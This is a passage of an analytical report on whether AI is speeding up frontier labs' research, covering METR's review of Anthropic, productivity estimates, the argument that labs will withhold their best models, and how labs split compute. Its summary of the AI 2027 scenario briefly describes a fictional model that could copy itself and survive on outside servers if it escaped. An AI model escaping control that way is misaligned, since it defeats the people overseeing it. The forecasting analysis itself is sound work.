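METR calls that share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now use AI to try far more of them.

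For now, AI mostly speeds up work that people direct. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported early signs that it might soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could name only the kinds of evidence removed: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So outsiders can't check METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause.

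Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The reason he and the company gave suggests they think rivals don't yet know some of what has made Anthropic faster.

Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. "About twice" is therefore safer to treat as a well-informed team's judgement than as a measurement.

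Readers also have to trust METR's independence. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, though it criticised these anyway. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

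### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The doubling matters under Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In its early November share sale filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models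 from July had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore agreed that research was much faster.

### Why staff output is weaker evidence

Other evidence from Anthropic measures its employees' output. These figures are larger than METR's but less directly related to what determines the gap, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Code review is now a bottleneck because people struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

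Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. Call the rise in code output M, and the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI β. In a standard economic model, in which research needs both code and other work, the researcher's total output rises by

U = M^β.

Kwa calls U the researcher uplift. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true figure could be higher.

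The estimated gain in total research output depends little on how easily code can replace other research work. If the two strongly complement each other, researchers would move time from coding to whatever was holding them up, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that they wrote at least 23 times as much code per hour. The time saved would raise their total output to about 2.75 times its earlier level. If code can largely replace other work, they would spend most of their time coding, and writing about five times as much code per hour would explain the eightfold rise. Their total output would then be about 2.9 times its earlier level.

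The calculation depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each finished task. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Staff may also be writing tools they would never have bothered to build by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

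In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

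There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) said an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company knew what "productivity" meant in the March survey. A fourfold increase could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times faster. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because people take on jobs that AI makes easy. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the increase in the first sense was about 1.55x.

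Redwood also offers a way to convert faster staff into faster AI progress. It assumes that research depends on labour and computing power in roughly equal measure, and that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. If staff work U times faster and computing power grows as before, then

speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓.

The table applies this formula to the estimates above.

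| Estimate | Staff speed-up | Implied speed-up in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's inference from merged code | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |

The formula is itself a guess. Redwood thinks the exponent on labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so a fourfold speed-up among staff would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Cotra estimates that staff would need to be about ten times faster for progress to double. On that estimate the October polls agree well with METR, while on Redwood's they imply a much larger acceleration. Staff output is therefore evidence that research has sped up, but the size of the speed-up has to be estimated from the models themselves.

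### Choosing experiments, and forecasts

People still choose most of the experiments at Anthropic, which could limit how far research automation goes. Anthropic compared next steps suggested by its models with the ones its researchers had chosen. At moments when the researcher had gone wrong, Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, a judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

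Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learned to choose experiments well, researchers who handed over the rest could direct far more work than before.

But the company also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas than it can pursue. Choosing well among these ideas matters more as the other work gets faster, because a lab short of computing power can't run every experiment.

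Forecasters have changed their minds since METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra writes that if each gain in speed helps produce the next, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on research automation. If that trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

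Both forecasts extend trends from a single company. Cotra's forecast starts from METR's figure, so it doesn't independently support that figure and would probably be later if the figure turned out to be too high.

### Internal models or models that anyone can buy

None of these estimates shows whether the speed-up comes from internal models or from models that rivals can also buy. If it comes mostly from public models, every well-funded lab can speed up, and a lab helps its rivals little by selling its latest model. If it comes mostly from the newest internal models, the lab that has them pulls ahead, and each release helps its rivals catch up. The gap between a lab's internal and public models can widen in both cases, but the lab has a strong research reason to hold models back only in the second.

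The timing suggests that much of the early speedup came from publicly available models. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, and Anthropic's staff didn't get wide access to Mythos Preview until 24 February 2026. In a passage that Redwood quotes, Anthropic argued that AI could have sped up the development of Mythos Preview only through earlier models. Redwood replies that this isn't reassuring, because a more capable model should speed up research even more. But the dates do mean that the acceleration began before Anthropic had a model so far ahead of its public ones.

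Code output supports the same conclusion. Much of its rise probably came before staff had wide access to Mythos Preview, as they learned to use Opus models and the tools around them. By Kwa's reading of Anthropic's figures, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Staff had wide access to Mythos Preview for only the last five weeks of the later quarter. If output had stayed at 2.5 times the old level until then, it would have had to average almost 11 times over those five weeks to produce the quarter's figure, well above the 8 times that Anthropic reported for the next quarter.

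*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

There is less evidence about what the newest internal models add. The March survey compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, so its fourfold figure includes the help staff already got from Opus. The October polls covered the most capable internal model, but their results aren't comparable enough with March's to isolate its effect. Access to a public model also doesn't always give rivals the same help, because Fable's filters block some frontier AI development. Labs can also run far more copies of a model than an ordinary customer can afford. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times as much computing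 power.

A rival with enough computing power could probably have matched much of Anthropic's speed-up through early 2026 with models it could buy or had built. That may be less true now, because Anthropic's newest internal models are further along the faster trend. METR's published figures don't separate the contribution of these internal models from that of the public ones.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

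No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For an earlier study, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them. That study examined what the models could do, whether they were aligned and how well the companies monitored them, but it did not estimate how much the models sped up research.

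In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one internal measure of progress, the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and loss falls over time at both companies. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. It also can't show how much of an improvement came from AI rather than from people or computing power.

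The public evidence for Google is weaker still. Alphabet, its parent company, says that AI generates half of Google's new code. Redwood warns that it is hard to work out a speed-up from the share of code AI writes, partly because people still spend time learning enough about a problem to direct the AI. Google's figure also covers the whole company, most of which doesn't do AI research.

A fair comparison would need the same measurements from each lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Knowing how much research AI does at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help show whether they have automated as much of it as Anthropic has. To show whether its pace has doubled too, each lab would also have to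 publish a progress trend that includes its internal models.

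## The argument that labs will keep their best models to themselves

If a lab's newest model makes its research much faster, the lab has a reason to keep that model from its rivals, which usually means keeping it from everyone else too. The best-known version of this argument is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors, until AI does nearly all of the company's research.

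### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

At the end of 2025, OpenBrain sells a model called Agent-0 and uses a better one, Agent-1, internally. It trained Agent-1 with AI research in mind, and by early 2026 the model lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. But several rival models, one of them open-weight, now match or beat Agent-0, so OpenBrain releases Agent-1. Late in 2026, when rivals seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

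In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain stops releasing its best models in January 2027. Its new model, Agent-2, triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, whereas the latest version of Agent-1 doubled it. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive on other people's servers if it escaped. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason for not releasing the model yet, but its real reason is that it wants to concentrate on its own research.

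A footnote adds two ordinary reasons for not releasing Agent-2 yet. Further training is still improving it a lot, so OpenBrain sees little point in turning it into a product now. Labs also often take a few months to release a model anyway, partly because they have to test it. Only about 200 staff, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do.

Agent-3 follows in March. It codes better than any person, and OpenBrain's algorithms now improve four times as fast as they would without AI. The company plans to keep the model internal for the foreseeable future, so its safety team does less of the usual work to stop outsiders misusing it. This would presumably delay a release if OpenBrain changed its mind.

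In the AI 2027 scenario, other American labs release models in July that are almost as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a distilled version of Agent-3. It is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but still outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain develops Agent-4 in September, and the public first hears of it a month later, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about its behaviour to the New York Times.

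| Model | First internal use | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times, later 2 times | Agent-1 in early 2026, Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Nothing |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 in June and 25 in August | Agent-3-mini in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Nothing |

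In the scenario, the gap widens even though OpenBrain never stops selling new models. Each time rivals catch up with its last product, the company releases one good enough to put it back in front, and it can do this without selling its best model.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes as much progress in the first half of 2027 as it would have made in 17 months at the old pace, and the public gets none of it until Agent-3-mini comes out in July. The speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, so overall progress is twice as fast in January and February, 2.5 times as fast from March to May, and 5.5 times as fast in June. The gap might be somewhat smaller, because Kokotajlo and colleagues leave minor releases out of the story.

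AI 2027 places the start of the gap in early 2026, even though OpenBrain releases Agent-1 around then. Safety researchers have long warned that AI able to do AI research could be dangerous, mainly because people would struggle to keep up with what was happening. OpenBrain uses this danger as an excuse to tell the public less. Because its models are best at AI research, the public's understanding of the frontier becomes increasingly outdated.

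In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a simpler reason for labs to withhold models. He expects them to release few new models while research is taking off, because they would rather use the resources to speed up the research further.

### How the story compares with events so far

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying the model was too dangerous. The fictional OpenBrain gives the same reason for withholding its model about nine months later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) treats the Anthropic case as an example of labs' normal practice of using new models internally first.

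Anthropic then published the model's test results, gave selected organisations access, and two months later released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public. OpenBrain, by contrast, tells a few dozen officials about Agent-2 and never releases it. A company that mainly wanted to keep a research advantage would have had little reason to release Fable 5 so soon, so Anthropic's stated reason is easier to believe than OpenBrain's.

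The public model also differs from the ones in the scenario. OpenBrain sells small models that are weaker than its best one at everything or nearly everything, while Anthropic sells the full model and passes certain requests to an older one. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney expected internal models to be furthest ahead in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Fable's filters cover much the same areas. So there is a gap in AI research like the one in the scenario, but most customers would hardly notice it.

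Anthropic may be slightly ahead of OpenBrain's schedule on research speed. Just before Agent-2 arrives, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving twice as fast as they would without AI, which makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 imply a figure of about 1.8. Those estimates are very uncertain, and they are relative to Anthropic's own recent past, when staff already had some AI help.

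The AI 2027 scenario looked too fast at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on the things it could measure ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. At that rate, the decision to withhold Agent-2 would come about 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 instead of 21, in December 2027. The acceleration that METR found would bring that date forward again.

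FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected superhuman coders to arrive later than they do in the scenario, partly because labs would have commercial reasons to do other things. A year later, it wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked alarmingly close to reality.

But the scenario's main prediction about model releases has yet to be tested. OpenBrain doesn't start keeping successive models for research, leaving the public with much weaker ones, until 2027. As of December 2026, no lab was known to have done that. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model isn't a clear case, because a lab that trains models one after another will often be using a newer model internally than the public has.

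### The argument step by step

Stix and colleagues, whose primer came from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Acharya and Delaney make the same case without a story. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A lab's best model makes its research much faster.
2. Faster research leads to a better model, which makes research faster again, so a small lead grows.
3. Releasing the model would give rivals the same help, or let them copy it.
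4. The lab gains more from withholding the model than it loses in sales.

Stix and colleagues put most weight on the possibility of a winner-takes-all race. If the first lab to automate its research can pull so far ahead that nobody catches up, it has a strong reason to keep its tools from rivals. They cite GPT-4 and Voice Engine, OpenAI's system for imitating a person's voice, as early evidence that labs can use a system internally for a long time. They admit that this evidence is limited. Neither example shows that a lab withheld a system to stay ahead of rivals in automating research, and Voice Engine can't do AI research.

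Acharya and Delaney, the latter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, question why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. They expect the gap to widen and think companies may never release some important systems. Their best example is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that only Google's staff can use. But Google trained the assistant on its private data, so it might have kept it internal even if it weren't worried about helping rivals.

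The first two premises don't give a lab any reason to withhold a model, because it can use the same model for research while selling it. Its researchers get the help either way. Withholding changes only what rivals can do and how the lab uses its computing power. A lab that weighs these things up should therefore withhold a model if

D + C > S,

where D is what it gains by denying rivals the model, C is the value of the extra research it can do with computing power that customers would otherwise use, and S is everything it would have gained from the release, including revenue.

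#### How much rivals would gain

D depends on how much better the newest model is at research than the models rivals already have. The scenario's figures suggest that this advantage matters little at first. With Agent-2, OpenBrain makes overall progress about twice as fast as it would without AI, while a rival with a model as good as the latest Agent-1 makes it 1.5 times as fast. In six months, OpenBrain would make as much progress as it would in 12 months without AI, and an otherwise equal rival would make nine months' worth. OpenBrain would therefore extend its lead by at most three months of such progress if it withheld Agent-2 for half a year, and it would give up half a year of Agent-2 sales.

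By August 2027 in the story, however, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 25 times as fast, against 10 times for DeepCent, China's leading lab. That works out to overall progress at 13 times the old pace for OpenBrain and 5.5 times for DeepCent. Even if the two labs were equal in every other way, OpenBrain's lead would grow each month by seven and a half months of progress at the old pace. So the case for withholding models may be weak at today's research speeds and still become very strong later.

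Anthropic seems closer to the earlier stage, since much of its early speed-up probably came from models that rivals could also buy.

#### Whether a lead keeps growing

People who doubt that a lead would keep growing often point to the computing power that experiments need. Alexander replies that most AI researchers consulted for the scenario said they would work somewhat faster with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. He thinks these modest gains would build on one another until the lab had superintelligence roughly a year later.

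Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 16 of whom doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven of the 25 named computing power as a possible limit. But only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

Withholding a model is worthwhile only if the lab's lead lasts, though the lead doesn't have to keep growing. If a lab held back its best model for a year and progress then slowed, its rivals could catch up, and the lab would have lost a year of sales for a temporary advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows only from two months in August to three in November, but research is moving so fast by then that even a two-month lead makes an enormous difference.

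#### Whether withholding keeps a model from rivals

Keeping a model internal stops rivals from distilling it or using it for their own research. But a lab can sell a model while blocking the uses that would help rivals most. Fable's filter for frontier AI development does roughly that, so it protects Anthropic's lead as well as serving the company's stated safety purpose.

If such filters work well, a lab can keep most of its sales without doing much to help others build AI, so it has less reason to withhold the whole model. The public would then get the best model for nearly everything except building AI. It is uncertain how well the filters can work, because much AI research is ordinary programming, which a lab can't block without annoying the software companies that pay for its models.

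Withholding a model also doesn't stop anyone from stealing it. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 a month after OpenBrain decides not to release it, so for a while DeepCent can use a model that American businesses can't. Acharya and Delaney describe real security failures. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

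They also point out that a country trying to reach the frontier would have to steal an internal model, because the public ones are already months old. The longer a lab withholds its best model, the more the model is worth to a thief. The argument still holds, since most rivals are companies that won't steal, but D is smaller for a lab with poor security, and good security is expensive and slow to build.

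#### Whether the gain is worth the lost sales

A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If that were true of every chip, a lab would have to earn $10 from customers for each dollar of computing power before serving customers became as attractive as research. But it probably wouldn't be, because a lab would do its most valuable research first.

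Another interviewee, a startup founder, thought people overestimate how much labs will keep secret. The founder said labs want to beat one another and need to raise something like $20 billion more every year, which means showing investors that revenue is growing. A researcher at a frontier lab argued that AI companies know much less than their customers about every field except AI, so they can gain more by selling their models to experts in those fields than by doing all the work themselves.

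A lab can withhold its best model at much lower cost if it sells a smaller, distilled one. It then loses only the difference between what customers would pay for the best model and what they pay for the smaller one. That difference may not be large if the smaller model is still better than anything rivals sell. OpenBrain also designs Agent-3-mini to use little compute, so that serving customers doesn't hold up its internal work.

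The argument therefore explains more convincingly why a lab would sell a weaker model than why it would sell nothing. It also applies mainly to labs with a comfortable lead. If a rival sells something better than the distilled model, customers can leave, and the lab may have to release its best model.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier lab, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. The interviewers asked them to suppose that AI could significantly speed up AI research, and then asked whether organisations would release such models or keep them internal. The researchers generally used "internal" to mean not available to the public, though governments might still have access.

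The study gives two counts of the answers. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. The results section covers only the 20 people who clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected labs to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers, including three who thought it would depend on the company.

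Field and colleagues don't explain where the 17 comes from. Part of the difference may come from the wording. Someone who expects labs to sell weakened versions of their best models could agree that the best ones will be "increasingly reserved" and still be counted as giving a complicated answer. But adding all six to the ten gives only 16, so the 17 must include someone from outside those two groups, unless it is a mistake. The results section gives the same number for an unrelated finding about how people expect research automation to develop.

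The ten-to-four split is the safer figure to use. Researchers who expected labs to withhold their best models outnumbered those who expected release by more than two to one, but they made up only half of those who gave a clear answer and 40% of everyone interviewed.

The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

| Outcome it favours | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
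| Internal | The lab needs its limited computing power for research | 10 |
| Internal | Others might misuse, copy or distil the model | 6 |
| Public | The lab needs revenue and investment, and its competitors are releasing models | 10 |
| Public | Governments would step in to stop labs keeping such models to themselves | 7 |
| Public | Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
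| Public | Customers have valuable uses that the lab couldn't develop itself | 4 |
| Public | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

These numbers show how many people mentioned each reason, not how many were persuaded by it. Ten people mentioned financial pressure, the most common argument for public release, but only four people expected release, so at least six of the ten didn't clearly predict it. Similarly, at least two of the 12 people who mentioned competitive advantage didn't clearly predict withholding.

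The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through other participants' recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They chose another seven because of papers related to automated AI research or self-improving AI. People who already take the subject seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Even in a random sample, an even split among 20 people would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

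All 11 people with frontier lab experience were research scientists. They know a lot about what a model is worth for research, but may know less about what investors expect or how executives decide on a release. The startup founder similarly complained that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence while their employers worry about raising money.

The study may also have sorted some answers inaccurately. Field and colleagues used Claude to put each person into a category, and the lead author alone worked out the list of reasons. They didn't measure whether a second person would have sorted the reasons the same way. With only 20 clear answers, moving two or three people to another category would noticeably change the result.

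The interviews are also more than a year old. They took place before Anthropic's research sped up and before it withheld Mythos Preview, so the researchers were mostly discussing something they hadn't seen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress. Some of the 25 may have been picturing a decision labs would face years later, when their finances and competition could look different.

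## Dividing computing power between customers and research

A chip that is running a model for a customer can't run a research agent or an experiment at the same time. Every model a lab sells therefore leaves less computing power for research, and C in the comparison above is the value of that lost research.

A lab that wants the most from its chips should move them from customers to research until one more chip would be worth the same in either use. The average value of a chip in each use is a poor guide, because a lab does its most promising research first and can turn away its least valuable customers first.

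### What the next chip is worth

One of Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested a tenfold return, which may hold for the first AI agents a lab runs. The return falls as the lab adds more agents, because they all share the same machines for their experiments.

Redwood's formula for converting faster staff into faster AI progress gives a sense of how quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the software part of it, by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

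(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a lab multiplies its research labour by n without adding chips for experiments, the next unit of labour is worth n^−0.45 times as much as before. The table starts from the interviewee's tenfold return and assumes that each unit of progress is worth the same to the lab.

| Research labour, relative to the start | Value of the next $1 spent on running agents |
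|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $7.30 |
| 3 | $6.10 |
| 5 | $4.80 |
| 10 | $3.50 |

Anthropic's accounts give a rough figure for the revenue from computing used to serve customers. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is about $2 of revenue for each dollar of computing, but most of the computing went to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers. If the share was a third in the second quarter, each dollar of computing used to serve customers brought in about $6.20.

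On these numbers, Anthropic should stop taking chips from customers to run more agents once it has roughly tripled its research labour. But the interviewee's figure was only a guess, and $6.20 is an average that ignores other costs and the fact that sales help pay for future chips. The stopping point could easily be half or twice as far away. Even so, a tenfold return on the first agents doesn't justify giving all of a lab's chips to research.

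### How AI 2027 divides the leading lab's chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how the leading lab would use its computing power up to the end of 2027. It measures the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
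| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The customers' share of the lab's computing power falls by more than half between 2026 and late 2027, but the lab adds so many chips that the amount customers get still grows, from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to about 2 million.

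The forecast is weak evidence that a shortage of chips would make labs withhold models. Dean shrinks the customers' share partly because he assumes the lab will delay its 2027 releases to use the new models for research. He has therefore assumed some of the withholding that his figures might seem to predict. He also calls this part of his work a best guess, unlike his better-informed forecasts of global chip production.

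Experiments may already have taken a much larger share in 2024 than Dean thought. Denain and Wu later estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing that year went to the final training runs of released models. Dean's 40% for training also covers models that a lab never releases, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If experiments started well above 4%, the rise to 35% would be smaller.

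### What the labs have and how they use it

Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 of the computing power that the largest labs had at the end of 2025.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About half research, half customers |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Perhaps 1 million for research |
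| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | About 60% research, 40% customers |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Google doesn't disclose how many of its chips DeepMind uses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's operating chips, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

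OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI used half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, and Epoch AI infers from its profit margin that it spent another $2.7 billion on serving customers, or about 40% of the total. Anthropic's customer share then fell to less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though its sales were growing very quickly. That is close to the 28% Dean forecast for 2026, but OpenAI's share in 2025 was far above the 30% he expected for that year.

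A lab can give a large share of its computing power to research without creating a large gap between its internal and public models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, during a half-year in which it gave more than two-thirds of its computing power to research. A lab can sell its best model using a small part of its chips if it limits usage or charges enough to keep demand down.

Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research computing power during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes a little over two-thirds of the company's computing power, that is about 8% of the total, twice what Dean forecast for 2026. But Dean counts only the chips that run the AI researchers, and Anthropic's figure may also include the chips used for their experiments.

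#### Renting more chips

A lab that wants more computing power for research doesn't have to take it from customers if it can rent more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%.

Some of the extra supply comes from other labs. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The allocation rule applies here between two companies, since xAI presumably expected to gain more from the rent than from using the chips itself.

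Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Growth like that lets a lab give more chips to both research and customers, but it can't last indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading labs that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the total supply. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply, and giving research more chips would more often mean giving customers fewer.

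A lab that doesn't own its chips could face shortages sooner. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its computing power, also compete with it and could put their own needs first.

A lab also cannot freely reassign all the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, which accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Epoch AI points out that a lab may have no operational control over such chips and so may be unable to use them for research.

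Deliberately slowing AI research would also change how labs divide their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish how they use their computing power so that outsiders can check whether they have slowed their research. In their hypothetical example, work on making AI more capable falls from about two-thirds of a lab's computing power to a fifth, and customers get just over half. This would probably narrow the gap between internal and public models, because research would slow and the lab would have more chips to run its best model for customers.

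### Why research can't use unlimited chips for agents

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and most tests involve training or running a model. If a lab doubles its number of AI agents but not its chips for experiments, the agents produce more ideas than the lab can test. The agents can reduce this problem a little by dropping weak ideas early and trying others on small models first.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling computing power as well makes it twice as fast. With the same computing power, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 13 times as fast. These figures may be too high, because the formula assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for missing experiments. That may not be true for some questions, such as whether a method still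 works in a very large model.

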